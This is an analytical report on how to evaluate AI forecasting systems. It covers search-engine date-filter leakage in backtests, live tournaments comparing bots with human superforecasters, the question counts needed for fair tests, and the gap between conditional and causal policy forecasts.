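An AI forecaster tested on past events can find the answer by searching the web, even if its training data doesn't contain it. Many builders rely on a search engine's date filter to prevent this. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested Google's filter in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), collecting about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the date limit, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%.

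One question, posed in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database first published in 2017, which its editors kept updating through 2023. It also let through a 2016 article whose text didn't reveal the answer but whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. A page can also reveal the answer by not mentioning an event. For a question about a war between the United States and Iran by 2024, the filter returned a timeline of the conflict up to 2025 that mentioned no war.

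El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect of leakage on 93 questions for which Google had returned a page that gave away the answer. A model scored 0.108 with pages that contained the answer or strong hints, 0.242 with clean pages, and 0.244 with no pages, so leakage accounted for nearly all of the apparent benefit of searching.

Even with every edited page removed, the search engine's ranking still reflects what people later found important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. Seeing results in that order gives a forecaster a hint about the future, even if every page predates the cutoff.

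### Questions that give away their answers

A model that knows the date of a backtest can sometimes infer an answer from the fact that the question has already resolved. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a builder uses the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if she had died. Paleka and colleagues, who give this example, found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for the same reason. Builders can avoid this problem by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the day of the test.

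Questions written from news reports have a similar flaw, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in advance. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on this dataset's four-option questions and gave it no news. It chose the right answer up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

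### Tuning on the test

A backtest without leakage can still mislead if the builder keeps adjusting the system to do well on it. Suppose a builder tries 20 equally good versions, and luck typically moves each score by 0.005. The best version will score about 0.009 better than the average, and that advantage will disappear on new questions.

Luck affects scores more when many questions depend on one event. In September 2024, a forecaster could have answered every question about US policy in 2025 as if one presidential candidate were certain to win. If that candidate won, this forecaster would probably have outscored one that allowed for both results, and a builder who picked the top scorer would be rewarding a lucky bet. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, so that no single election or pandemic decides the ranking.

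### FiveThirtyNine

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine, based on GPT-4o. The center's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* reports that on 177 past events the bot's accuracy was 87.7%, give or take 1.4 points, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. The bot's Brier score was 0.0934 and the crowd's was 0.0952, but only the bot's score included Platt scaling. Without it, the bot's score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's.

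Readers soon reported signs of leakage in comments on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong. One of the Center's example questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. A reader searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran", limiting the results to before October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 2024. The bot's code checked for such dates, but this article's hidden date label also showed 2022.

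Danny Halawi, who had led an early study of language models as forecasters, then ran the Center's code on 324 questions opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, which put the bot about halfway between the crowd and someone who always says 50%. This was one person's informal check, and it doesn't show which flaw mattered most. But the original lead was only 0.0018, so even slight leakage could have produced it.

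### The AIA Forecaster's claim

A year later, Alur and colleagues made a more careful claim about Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster. On 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, they report a Brier score of 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for the superforecasters. A difference this small could easily be luck (p = 0.15), so they describe the two as statistically indistinguishable. To check whether Platt scaling had given their system an unfair advantage, they applied the best possible scaling to the superforecasters' answers, and the system still stayed ahead.

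They found leakage in about 1.65% of search results. One search about the fashion company Tapestry, limited to 21 July 2024, returned its share price from July 2025 because the page contained a live price display. Each forecast draws on many results, so the share of forecasts affected can be much higher. With 60 results per forecast and leaks scattered at random, about 63% of forecasts would include at least one leak.

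Alur and colleagues tested how much the leaks could have affected the score. They used a language model to flag suspicious results, then replaced the forecast with 50% on every question that had at least five flags. The score, measured before the final adjustments, worsened slightly, from 0.1159 to 0.1166. This suggests that the leaks had little effect, but the test is not conclusive because the model missed 9 of the 25 leaks that people found in a sample.

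Leakage can also change which model looks best. On a second set of questions, from busy prediction markets, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0.1076, well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.1195. Alur and colleagues called this result a mirage. About 17% of the model's news searches had returned leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions, and it had made better use of the leaks than the other models.

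The strongest evidence against leakage is the system's live test on 64 open market questions, where it scored 0.1002, slightly better than the market price's 0.1111. But 64 questions are too few to show that it beat the market, they resolved within two weeks, and no superforecasters took part. On the larger backtest of market questions, the market scored better, with 0.1106 to the system's 0.1258. The evidence suggests that the system was a good forecaster, but not that it had matched superforecasters on questions whose answers nobody yet knew.

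### Frozen archives

A builder can prevent leakage through edited pages by saving the pages when the question is asked and letting the forecaster search only those copies. FutureSearch did this for Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), the set of 1,417 questions that Liptay and colleagues used for the Gemini comparison. The questions date from October 2025, resolved by the end of that year, and cover subjects such as regulation, court cases, diplomacy and markets. Each question has about 10,000 saved pages.

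Liptay and colleagues ran four leading models on BTF-2, first letting each do its own research and then giving all four the same research summaries. The table lists the models' Brier scores.

| Model | Own research | Same summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Claude's lead disappeared when it couldn't choose its own searches, which suggests that the lead came from finding evidence rather than interpreting it. This would be hard to show in a live test, because the web changes between runs.

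The archive also lets experts trace mistakes. One question asked whether Brazil's lower house would pass a recycling and waste bill by the end of 2025. Claude gave a 30% chance because the house had repeatedly scheduled votes and not held them. Its 17 searches were about bill numbers and procedure, and none mentioned COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host. The summit gave the government a strong reason to pass the bill. FutureSearch's own system took the summit into account and gave 70%. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit.

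That system scored 0.119 on most of the same questions, the best result reported. But Liptay and colleagues say BTF-2 made it possible to build the system, so tuning may have inflated its score.

BTF-2 has other weaknesses. All the questions come from one three-month period, so one unexpected event could affect many of them. The archive also becomes unusable for newer models. Liptay and colleagues excluded Claude Opus 4.7, which has a January 2026 cutoff, because it showed signs of having been trained on the outcomes. El Lahib and colleagues point out that FutureSearch's method orders the saved pages by today's Google rankings, so later events can still influence what a forecaster reads first. The scores also compare AI systems only with one another, not with superforecasters.

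### What a government buyer should ask

A buyer should first ask which exact model produced the score, when its maker released it, and how it scored on questions that resolved after that date. If the vendor says it told the model to ignore later events, the buyer should disregard the result. If the system could search the web, the buyer should ask for the saved pages and have staff check a sample, including the sidebars, for anything written after the forecast date.

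Policymakers also need to know how the vendor chose the questions and how many versions of the system it tried on them. A score is much stronger evidence if it comes from questions the vendor set aside and used only once, after finishing the system. Any comparison with human forecasters should use forecasts made on the same date, and the vendor should recalibrate both sets of forecasts or neither.

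The buyer also needs the margin of error. Even BTF-2, with 1,417 questions, can detect only differences of about 0.004 or more, and the AIA Forecaster's lead over the superforecasters was smaller than that. An overall score can be good even when results on the buyer's subject are poor, so the vendor should report results on that subject separately, with the number of questions they are based on.

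A vendor with good answers to all of this may still have missed some leakage. Before signing a contract, an agency can write a few dozen questions that will resolve within weeks and have the vendor submit forecasts before they do. A few dozen questions are too few to rank good systems, but they would probably have exposed a gap as large as the one Halawi found in FiveThirtyNine.

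## Testing AI against expert forecasters on future events

A live test collects forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, so the answer can't leak to the forecaster. Human experts can also take part, which they can't sensibly do in a backtest on events they remember. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review of 11 analyses, does not treat the backtests of FiveThirtyNine and the AIA Forecaster as proof that a bot can match a superforecaster, and calls for more live tournaments instead.

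Three live tests compare AI with good human forecasters in different ways. ForecastBench compares single AI systems with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters who answered in 2024. Metaculus's FutureEval puts a team of ten bots against a team of ten paid experts, called Pro forecasters, on the same questions at the same time. The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone and ranks people and bots individually.

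### ForecastBench

ForecastBench has two types of question. A program generates dataset questions by filling in templates with data from series such as ACLED's conflict counts, economic statistics and share prices. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better measure of human-like judgment, because they often concern one-off events. Dataset questions mostly reward looking up numbers and working out base rates, which language models do well.

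AI systems caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that Cassi's system had become the first AI to pass them on market questions. On both types combined, the superforecasters' lead over Cassi could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The same comparison gave p-values of 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The institute concluded that the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters but had not overtaken them.

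The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, when the institute last polled superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the superforecasters and the latest models have no questions in common. On market questions, the difficulty adjustment handles this by comparing each forecaster with the market prices of the day. This assumes that beating the market by a given margin is as hard now as it was in July 2024. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* describes Kalshi and Polymarket as increasingly full of AI traders, which may have made prices more accurate. If so, the superforecasters' 2024 margin is harder for an AI system to match now than it was for them to achieve then. But superforecasters can now use AI for their own research and might do better than they did in 2024.

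Only new human forecasts can settle this. The institute planned another round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes what the market questions measure. The company has a commercial stake in the dispute, but its examples are fair. One market question asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and another whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases settle both, so they are more like dataset questions than questions about the novel crises that worry officials.

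Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Of the forecasters that Dominus could test in August, 442 did worse than the price they had been given. The two that came closest to beating it convincingly were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. Since the superforecasters could see prices too, they and the AI systems started from nearly the same number. That pulls their scores together and makes parity easier to reach, even if one side has much better judgment.

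### FutureEval

FutureEval avoids the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that in early 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions and ten Pro forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus chose the Pros for their records on its platform. For the bot team, it chose the ten bots that performed best on questions the Pros had not answered. Choosing the ten bots with the best scores on the shared questions would have rewarded lucky guesses and inflated the team's result.

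The Pros had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and comments. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half, so they sometimes had slightly more recent news, but they could not see the Pros' answers. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

Metaculus compares the two teams by the probability each gave to what actually happened:

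Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The bots would score −20 if they gave the eventual outcome a 49% probability and the Pros gave it 60%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
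| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four seasons, then closed most of the gap with the Pros within a year. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the Pros' remaining lead is equivalent to giving the outcome 60% when the bots give 59.8%, and is far from significant (p = 0.935). The summer result is closer to zero than the spring one, but it is less precise because the approximate interval in the last row, calculated from Wilson's p-value, is wider.

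The individual rankings favour the Pros more than the team comparison does. Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the first four. Metaculus warns that these rankings are less reliable than the team comparison, because ranking more individuals makes it more likely that luck has put some of them in the wrong place.

In the spring results, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins when they won. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on yes/no and multiple-choice ones, though the samples were small. The scores also leave out some of the bots' worst mistakes, because Metaculus's system rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's allowed range. A finance ministry using the same bot would not have this check.

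### The Metaculus Cup

Hundreds of entrants compete in each season's Metaculus Cup, which poses about fifty questions on subjects such as oil prices, disease outbreaks and elections. Forecasters score higher the longer their predictions stay close to the truth, so it helps to answer early and update often. This gives programs an advantage, because they can work around the clock and most human entrants have jobs.

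People took the first two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, and an AI system from Preseen came third. Metaculus users then put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten. A bot won it on 5 September, the first time one had done so. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also came second and fifth, while people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot alone, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

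This was a notable win, but not over the best available human team. The Cup's human entrants are volunteers who compete alone and aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. The ranking also changes a lot from season to season. Partway through the summer, only two of the people in the spring top ten were still in it, along with two of the bots, and one Preseen bot, Preseen-Chestnut, had dropped to 40th. The next Cup is scheduled to run until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

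Some people who follow these contests closely have changed their minds. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close. His change of mind suggests that the old view has become hard to defend, although he works with Preseen.

### Why "not significantly different" is not "equal"

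A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real difference. Cassi's p-value of 0.41 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the superforecasters would lead by at least this much by chance in 41% of tests. Neither this figure nor FutureEval's p-value of 0.935 is the probability that the forecasters being compared are equally accurate.

A large p-value can come from a tiny gap or from a test too small to detect a big one. Google DeepMind (p = 0.14) and Cassi (p = 0.41) both count as "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, but Google DeepMind's result leans noticeably towards the superforecasters being better. A vendor could truthfully describe any system this way if the test had few enough questions.

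The confidence interval for spring runs from the bots being almost five points behind the Pros to about two points ahead. A gap of almost five points would be like giving an outcome 57% when the Pros gave it 60%. *FutureEval Spring Results* warns readers not to confuse this result with a tie.

To show that two forecasters are equal for practical purposes, the organiser has to decide in advance what gap would be too small to matter, then show that the whole interval around the measured gap falls within that limit. If Metaculus had set the limit at five points either way, the spring result would have narrowly qualified, but the summer result would not, even though its measured gap was smaller.

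### How many questions a fair test needs

Suppose an AI forecaster and a human team answer the same questions, and the AI's true Brier score is 0.01 better. On each question, the tester subtracts one squared error from the other. If the AI forecasts 70%, the humans forecast 60% and the event happens, the AI's error is smaller by 0.07. If the event doesn't happen, the AI's error is larger by 0.13. Both differences are much larger than the 0.01 the tester is trying to detect, so the tester has to average over many questions to reduce the noise.

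Let σ be the standard deviation of these differences and δ the true gap. The number of independent questions needed is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With δ at 0.01 and an assumed σ of 0.15, n is 42², or about 1,760 questions. If σ were only 0.10, about 780 would be enough. FutureSearch could measure smaller gaps with its 1,417 archived questions because it was comparing AI systems with one another, and their forecasts tend to be similar.

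Under the same assumption, a test with 99 questions, the number the two FutureEval teams shared in spring, would detect a gap of 0.01 only about one time in ten. It could reliably detect a gap of about 0.042, roughly the gap between superforecasters and ordinary people on ForecastBench. FutureEval uses a different score, so these figures are only a rough guide to the power of its test. At 99 questions a season, Metaculus would need about 18 seasons to reach 1,760 questions, and the models would have changed many times by then.

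Adding more AI forecasts to ForecastBench can't reduce the uncertainty in the superforecasters' score, which depends on their answers from July 2024. A new system joins the main leaderboard after 50 days, so its early scores come from questions that resolved quickly. Bastani and colleagues found that it took about that long to estimate performance reliably.

The test needs even more questions if some of them depend on the same event. For example, oil prices, shipping costs and inflation may all depend on whether the Strait of Hormuz reopens. Suppose the questions come in groups of five, and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3. The required number of questions is then 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, or nearly 3,900. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight in its bot tournament, but it weights all the Pro questions equally.

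In a small tournament, a worse forecaster can beat a better one by luck. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) cites a simulation that compared a perfect forecaster with a noisy one whose probabilities were off by about 6.5%. With 50 questions, about as many as in the Metaculus Cup, the noisy forecaster won 24% of the time. Luck plays a larger role in who finishes at the top when there are more entrants. If half of the serious contenders in the summer Cup were bots and all contenders were equally skilled, bots would take the first two places about a quarter of the time.

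### One forecaster against a crowd

A reader of work by Bastani and colleagues objected that ForecastBench compares a single AI system with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. A crowd's median is usually more accurate than most of its members, so it is harder to match than a typical superforecaster. If superforecasters' answers to a question typically have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, their average has a Brier score 0.01 better than a typical member's. An AI system that matched the crowd's median would then score about 0.01 better than the typical superforecaster.

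Many of the AI entries, including Cassi's and xAI's, combine several forecasts, though these share more mistakes than forecasts from different people do. In the spring FutureEval, the best bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, and the ten-bot team scored −1.25. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored lower, at −12.08.

This makes it puzzling that one AI system can match a crowd of superforecasters on ForecastBench while four individual Pros beat every bot in FutureEval. Luck and the different questions may each explain part of it. Another likely reason is that the Pros could read one another's forecasts before settling on their own, so each Pro's answer already contained some of the group's knowledge.

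Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* similarly argues that ForecastBench does not capture what superforecasters gain by working together or by revising their forecasts as news arrives. The benchmark also uses only yes/no questions, while most of the company's clients want a range of outcomes with probabilities and reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026.

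Policymakers should compare the AI with whatever it would replace. For a ministry that already pays for a panel of experts, that is the whole panel. For one that relies on a single desk officer, it is that officer, who is much easier to match. Cost and speed also matter. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes.

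### What trading profits show

Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. Hindustan Times puts the final figure at $1.94 million and calls it the sixth-best return in the market's history. Profits are appealing evidence of forecasting skill because nobody can earn them by testing on past events, and because other traders lose money when the AI is right.

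Luck alone could produce a record like this if enough people tried. At fair odds, the chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million is at most about 1 in 55,000, because otherwise the bets would be profitable on average. But if a million people each started with $35 and kept staking everything they had, about 18 of them could succeed. Newspapers would interview those winners, not the people who lost $35 with an AI system.

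Luck is a less convincing explanation if the bets were numerous and small. Astral Codex Ten describes AI traders that bet on hundreds of markets every week, and good and bad luck largely cancel out over that many bets. Summer's profits probably reflect a real advantage, but it may be speed rather than foresight. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 40 cents, and news arrives that makes the event 90% likely, a program that reads the news first and buys at 40 cents makes an average profit of 50 cents. An ordinary reader might reach the same 90% ten minutes later, after the price has moved and the profit is gone. That speed is valuable to a trader but makes little difference to an official planning next year's budget.

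Traders can also choose their questions. An AI system that is worse than the market on most subjects can still make money if it bets only where prices are obviously wrong, for instance because other traders have misread the resolution criteria. Officials, however, need a good answer to whatever question they face. When Astral Codex Ten asked whether the trader could multiply the money by the same factor again, the answer was no, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and similar systems were competing for the rest.

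FutureSearch's record on Kalshi is more modest. Its $100,000 portfolio gained 6% between June and September 2026, but this shows little unless we know how risky the bets were. Its founder told Astral Codex Ten that the company was beating the stock market by 25%, though the blog notes that this could be luck. To compare a trading record with a forecasting test, a buyer would need the records of every account the company had opened, including the failed ones, and the probability the system gave before each trade.

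### Is there a ceiling on accuracy?

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. It does not extend this claim to conditional questions or very distant events. The live tests provide better evidence that AI equals top humans, within a wide margin of error, than that it beats them. Even on traditional questions, people disagree about whether AI will far surpass human experts or stop near their level.

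The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. Computers far surpassed people at chess because human limitations matter a great deal in that game. In geopolitics, they argue, most of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves, and the best people are already close to the limit of what can be predicted.

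The dispute is about the size of p(1 − p), the part of the Brier score that remains even for a perfect forecaster. Superforecasters score about 0.097 on ForecastBench. If 0.090 of that is unavoidable, a perfect AI could beat them by only 0.007, and a test would need about 3,600 questions to detect that lead under the assumptions above. If only 0.050 is unavoidable, the possible lead is 0.047, and about 80 questions would be enough.

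Nobody can observe the true probability of a single election result, so nobody can directly measure how much forecasting error is unavoidable. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Some of what ordinary forecasters would have called chance was therefore predictable. The same may be true of what looks like chance to superforecasters, but the study can't show that. Chaos in the atmosphere makes weather forecasts essentially random after about 15 days. Political forecasts may also have limits, which probably differ between a vote in parliament and a coup.

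The main reply to Kapoor and Narayanan is that bots are improving. Astral Codex Ten puts the rate at about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale, which would put them well beyond the best people by mid-2027. Earlier extrapolations were, if anything, too cautious. In 2025, Lu's straight-line projection was that models would reach expert level by May 2027. In January 2026, Bastani and colleagues estimated parity on ForecastBench in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027, and the institute was reporting likely parity by July.

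The trend is good evidence that AI would catch up with expert forecasters, but weaker evidence that it will keep improving beyond them, because progress can look the same whether or not there is a ceiling. Results from the two most recent FutureEval seasons don't show whether there is one, since the bots' improvement from −1.25 to −0.26 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784). Astral Codex Ten generally disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan but admits it has found no decisive refutation of their prediction. It expects strong hints within a year and a clear answer within two.

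A clear answer will need a better test than any of the three. The prediction is about geopolitics, so a lead in finance, where Astral Codex Ten judged in July that bots had a slight advantage, wouldn't refute it. The test should use well over a thousand questions about elections, wars and treaties, and have human teams answer them at the same time as the AI. The organisers would have to say beforehand how large a lead counts as meaningful and which tools the humans may use. The choice of tools matters because a human team that consulted the AI could hardly fall far behind it, and Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, already treats the company's AI as another professional forecaster to consult.

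If AI systems then led by 0.02 or 0.03 for several seasons, Kapoor and Narayanan would be wrong. Equal scores over a long period would support them if AI was still improving at other tasks. Even then, AI might be limited by the information it could get rather than by how predictable the events were. People can still visit a border town or telephone a minister's aide, and a forecaster given what they learned might do better than both the AI systems and the expert forecasters.

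## Forecasting what a policy would do

ForecastBench, FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup all measure how well forecasters predict what will happen. An official deciding on a policy needs to compare what would happen with the policy and without it. It is easy to word the question so that even an accurate answer doesn't provide that comparison.

A conditional forecast, written P(outcome | policy), is the probability of an outcome in futures where the government turns out to adopt the policy. A causal forecast, written P(outcome | do(policy)), is the probability of the outcome if someone deliberately brings the policy about. The two can be very different. For example, rain is likely on days when many people carry umbrellas, but handing out umbrellas doesn't make rain more likely.

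Most forecasting systems have a track record only on plain forecasts, P(outcome), because these can be checked against what happens. A forecast of a policy's effect can't be fully checked this way, because once a government has acted, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't.

### A helpful policy that looks harmful

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a financial crisis next year. The government would offer emergency loans to companies in 80% of crises and in 20% of calm periods. The table shows the chance of a sharp rise in unemployment.

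| | With the loans | Without the loans |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 50% | 60% |
| Calm period | 10% | 20% |

The loans reduce the risk by ten points in either case. But governments mostly offer them in crises, so 80% of the futures with loans are crises, compared with 20% of the futures without them. The conditional forecasts are therefore

With loans: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%
Without loans: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%

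Read as the effect of the policy, these numbers suggest that the loans raise the risk by 14 points. For the causal forecasts, the chance of a crisis stays at 50% whatever the government decides:

With loans: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%
Without loans: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

Statisticians call the crisis a confounder because it affects both the decision and the outcome. The conditional forecasts of 42% and 28% are perfectly calibrated, so no accuracy test would reveal a problem. Unemployment currently jumps in 35% of all possible futures. An official who stopped offering the loans because of these forecasts would raise that to 40%, while always offering them would lower it to 30%.

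AI forecasters give misleading answers of this kind in practice. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause over $1 billion of damage if the United States legislated a pause in training the most advanced models before the end of 2026. The model's forecast was 62% if the pause became law and 8% if it didn't. It put the chance of a pause passing at 1.5%, and predicted that Congress would pass one only after some shock, which would probably also cause the damage. The 62% and 8% figures are a sensible answer to a conditional question, but a policymaker who saw nothing else could conclude that a pause makes such damage about eight times as likely.

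### Why prediction markets have the same flaw

In a conditional prediction market, people bet on an outcome and get their money back if the condition isn't met. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that governments use such markets to choose policies, a system he calls futarchy. The government would compare prices in two markets, one conditional on adopting the policy and the other on not adopting it.

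In the loans example, well-informed traders would pay 42 cents and 28 cents for contracts that pay $1 if unemployment jumps, and policymakers who followed those prices would choose the wrong policy. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the general point in 2015. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives the example of a market on nuclear war if President Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of American and Russian forces fighting. They would also reason that a president who gave that order might be in the mood to take other risks, so the price would include dangers that the no-fly zone itself doesn't cause.

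Promising to follow the market doesn't necessarily help. Dynomight imagines an organiser who will flip whichever of two coins has the higher contract price. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails, so A is the better choice for anyone who wants heads. But if traders may find out which kind of coin B is before the market closes, they will pay more for B's contract than for A's. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will fall, the organiser will flip A instead, and B's buyers will get their money back.

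Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders, and they did bid coin B's price far above A's. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts the result but argues that the bias arises only when people learn something new between setting prices and deciding. In Bailey's experiment, the organiser revealed coin B's type a day before the market closed, and the final prices were sound. Hanson proposes announcing when the decision will happen, letting people with inside knowledge trade, and using the prices from just before the decision. If the timing is uncertain, the organiser can run a new market at each possible decision point, with waiting as one of the options.

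This would work in the loans example. Traders who knew whether a crisis had begun would compare 50% with 60%, or 10% with 20%, and the loans would look helpful either way. But traders need to know everything relevant that the officials know. Governments often act on intelligence they can't publish, and they could hardly let their intelligence officers trade on it. Dynomight thinks conditional markets are still worth running if people treat their prices as one piece of evidence, to be viewed as sceptically as any other correlation.

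### Making some decisions at random

If the government tossed a coin to decide whether to make the loans, crises would be equally common with and without them. The conditional forecasts would then be 30% and 40%, the same as the causal ones. Medical researchers assign patients to treatments at random for the same reason.

*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a theorem by Chen and colleagues: if a market's prices determine the decision, traders always do best by being honest only if every option has some chance of being chosen. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that the option that looks best can still get nearly all of the probability. The organiser must then pay more when an unlikely option is chosen, to make up for how rarely that happens. For an option with a 1% chance, payouts must be 100 times as large.

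Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) explain the objection to randomising in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*: the government must sometimes choose an option that is forecast to do worse. Few ministers could defend cancelling a vaccination campaign because of a random number. Wang and Pfeiffer propose scoring forecasters against other evidence about the right choice rather than against what eventually happens. The government can then always pick the option that looks best, but only if it has such evidence.

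In a passage quoted by the commenter vin, Hanson suggests a less demanding kind of randomisation, in which a government randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise make. In the loans example, 80% of the futures in which the government wants to offer loans are crises. If it randomly withheld them, unemployment would jump in 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52% of cases, compared with 42% when the loans went ahead. The difference of ten points is the loans' true benefit. However, bets on what happens after a random rejection would be refunded at least 95% of the time, so traders would have little reason to research them carefully.

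### Conditioning on more variables

Forecasters can also avoid the mistake by giving separate forecasts for crises and calm periods, then weighting them by how likely each is. If *c* stands for the state of the world before the decision, then

P(outcome | do(policy)) = Σ P(c) × P(outcome | policy, c)

The causal forecasts of 30% and 40% above were calculated this way. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested the method to Scott Alexander, who describes it in Astral Codex Ten. Ten yes/no variables would require 2,048 forecasts, two for each combination. No human panel would make that many, but at $1 a forecast an AI system could do so for about $2,000.

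The formula gives the right answer only if *c* includes every important confounder, and no test can confirm that it does. If the government offers loans mainly in the worst crises, for example, controlling only for whether there is a crisis leaves some of the bias. Adding the wrong variables can also cause errors. Sanctions may work by cutting a country's oil revenue, so comparing futures with the same oil revenue would hide their effect. Alexander reports that at least one company uses something like this method but that there are no studies of how well it works.

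### Asking for the causal answer directly

The simplest approach is to tell the AI forecaster to answer the causal question. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer conditional forecasts, according to Astral Codex Ten, and FutureSearch also sells what it calls decision forecasts.

For a conditional forecast, the user states an outcome and a condition. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* explains that the system forecasts the outcome with and without the condition in a single process, so that the two forecasts are consistent. For a decision forecast, the user lists between 2 and 50 options, such as grants of $0, $300,000 and $2 million, and the system gives a probability, quantity or date for each. The default instructions, described in FutureSearch's *Decision*, require the forecaster to assume that the decision will happen soon, to account for other people's reactions, and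 not to treat the choice as a clue about what the world is like.

Users can replace these assumptions, and doing so may change the forecast. For example, a grant has little effect on whether a study gets done if another funder would step in after a rejection, but it may be decisive if nobody else would pay. An official needs to know which assumption the forecast uses.

FutureSearch also gives the example of replacing Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He controls about 61% of the votes, so the board can't remove him. In a conditional forecast, the forecaster would have to consider why he had left, and the reason, perhaps illness or a scandal, could affect the share price. In a decision forecast, the forecaster assumes only that someone else takes over.

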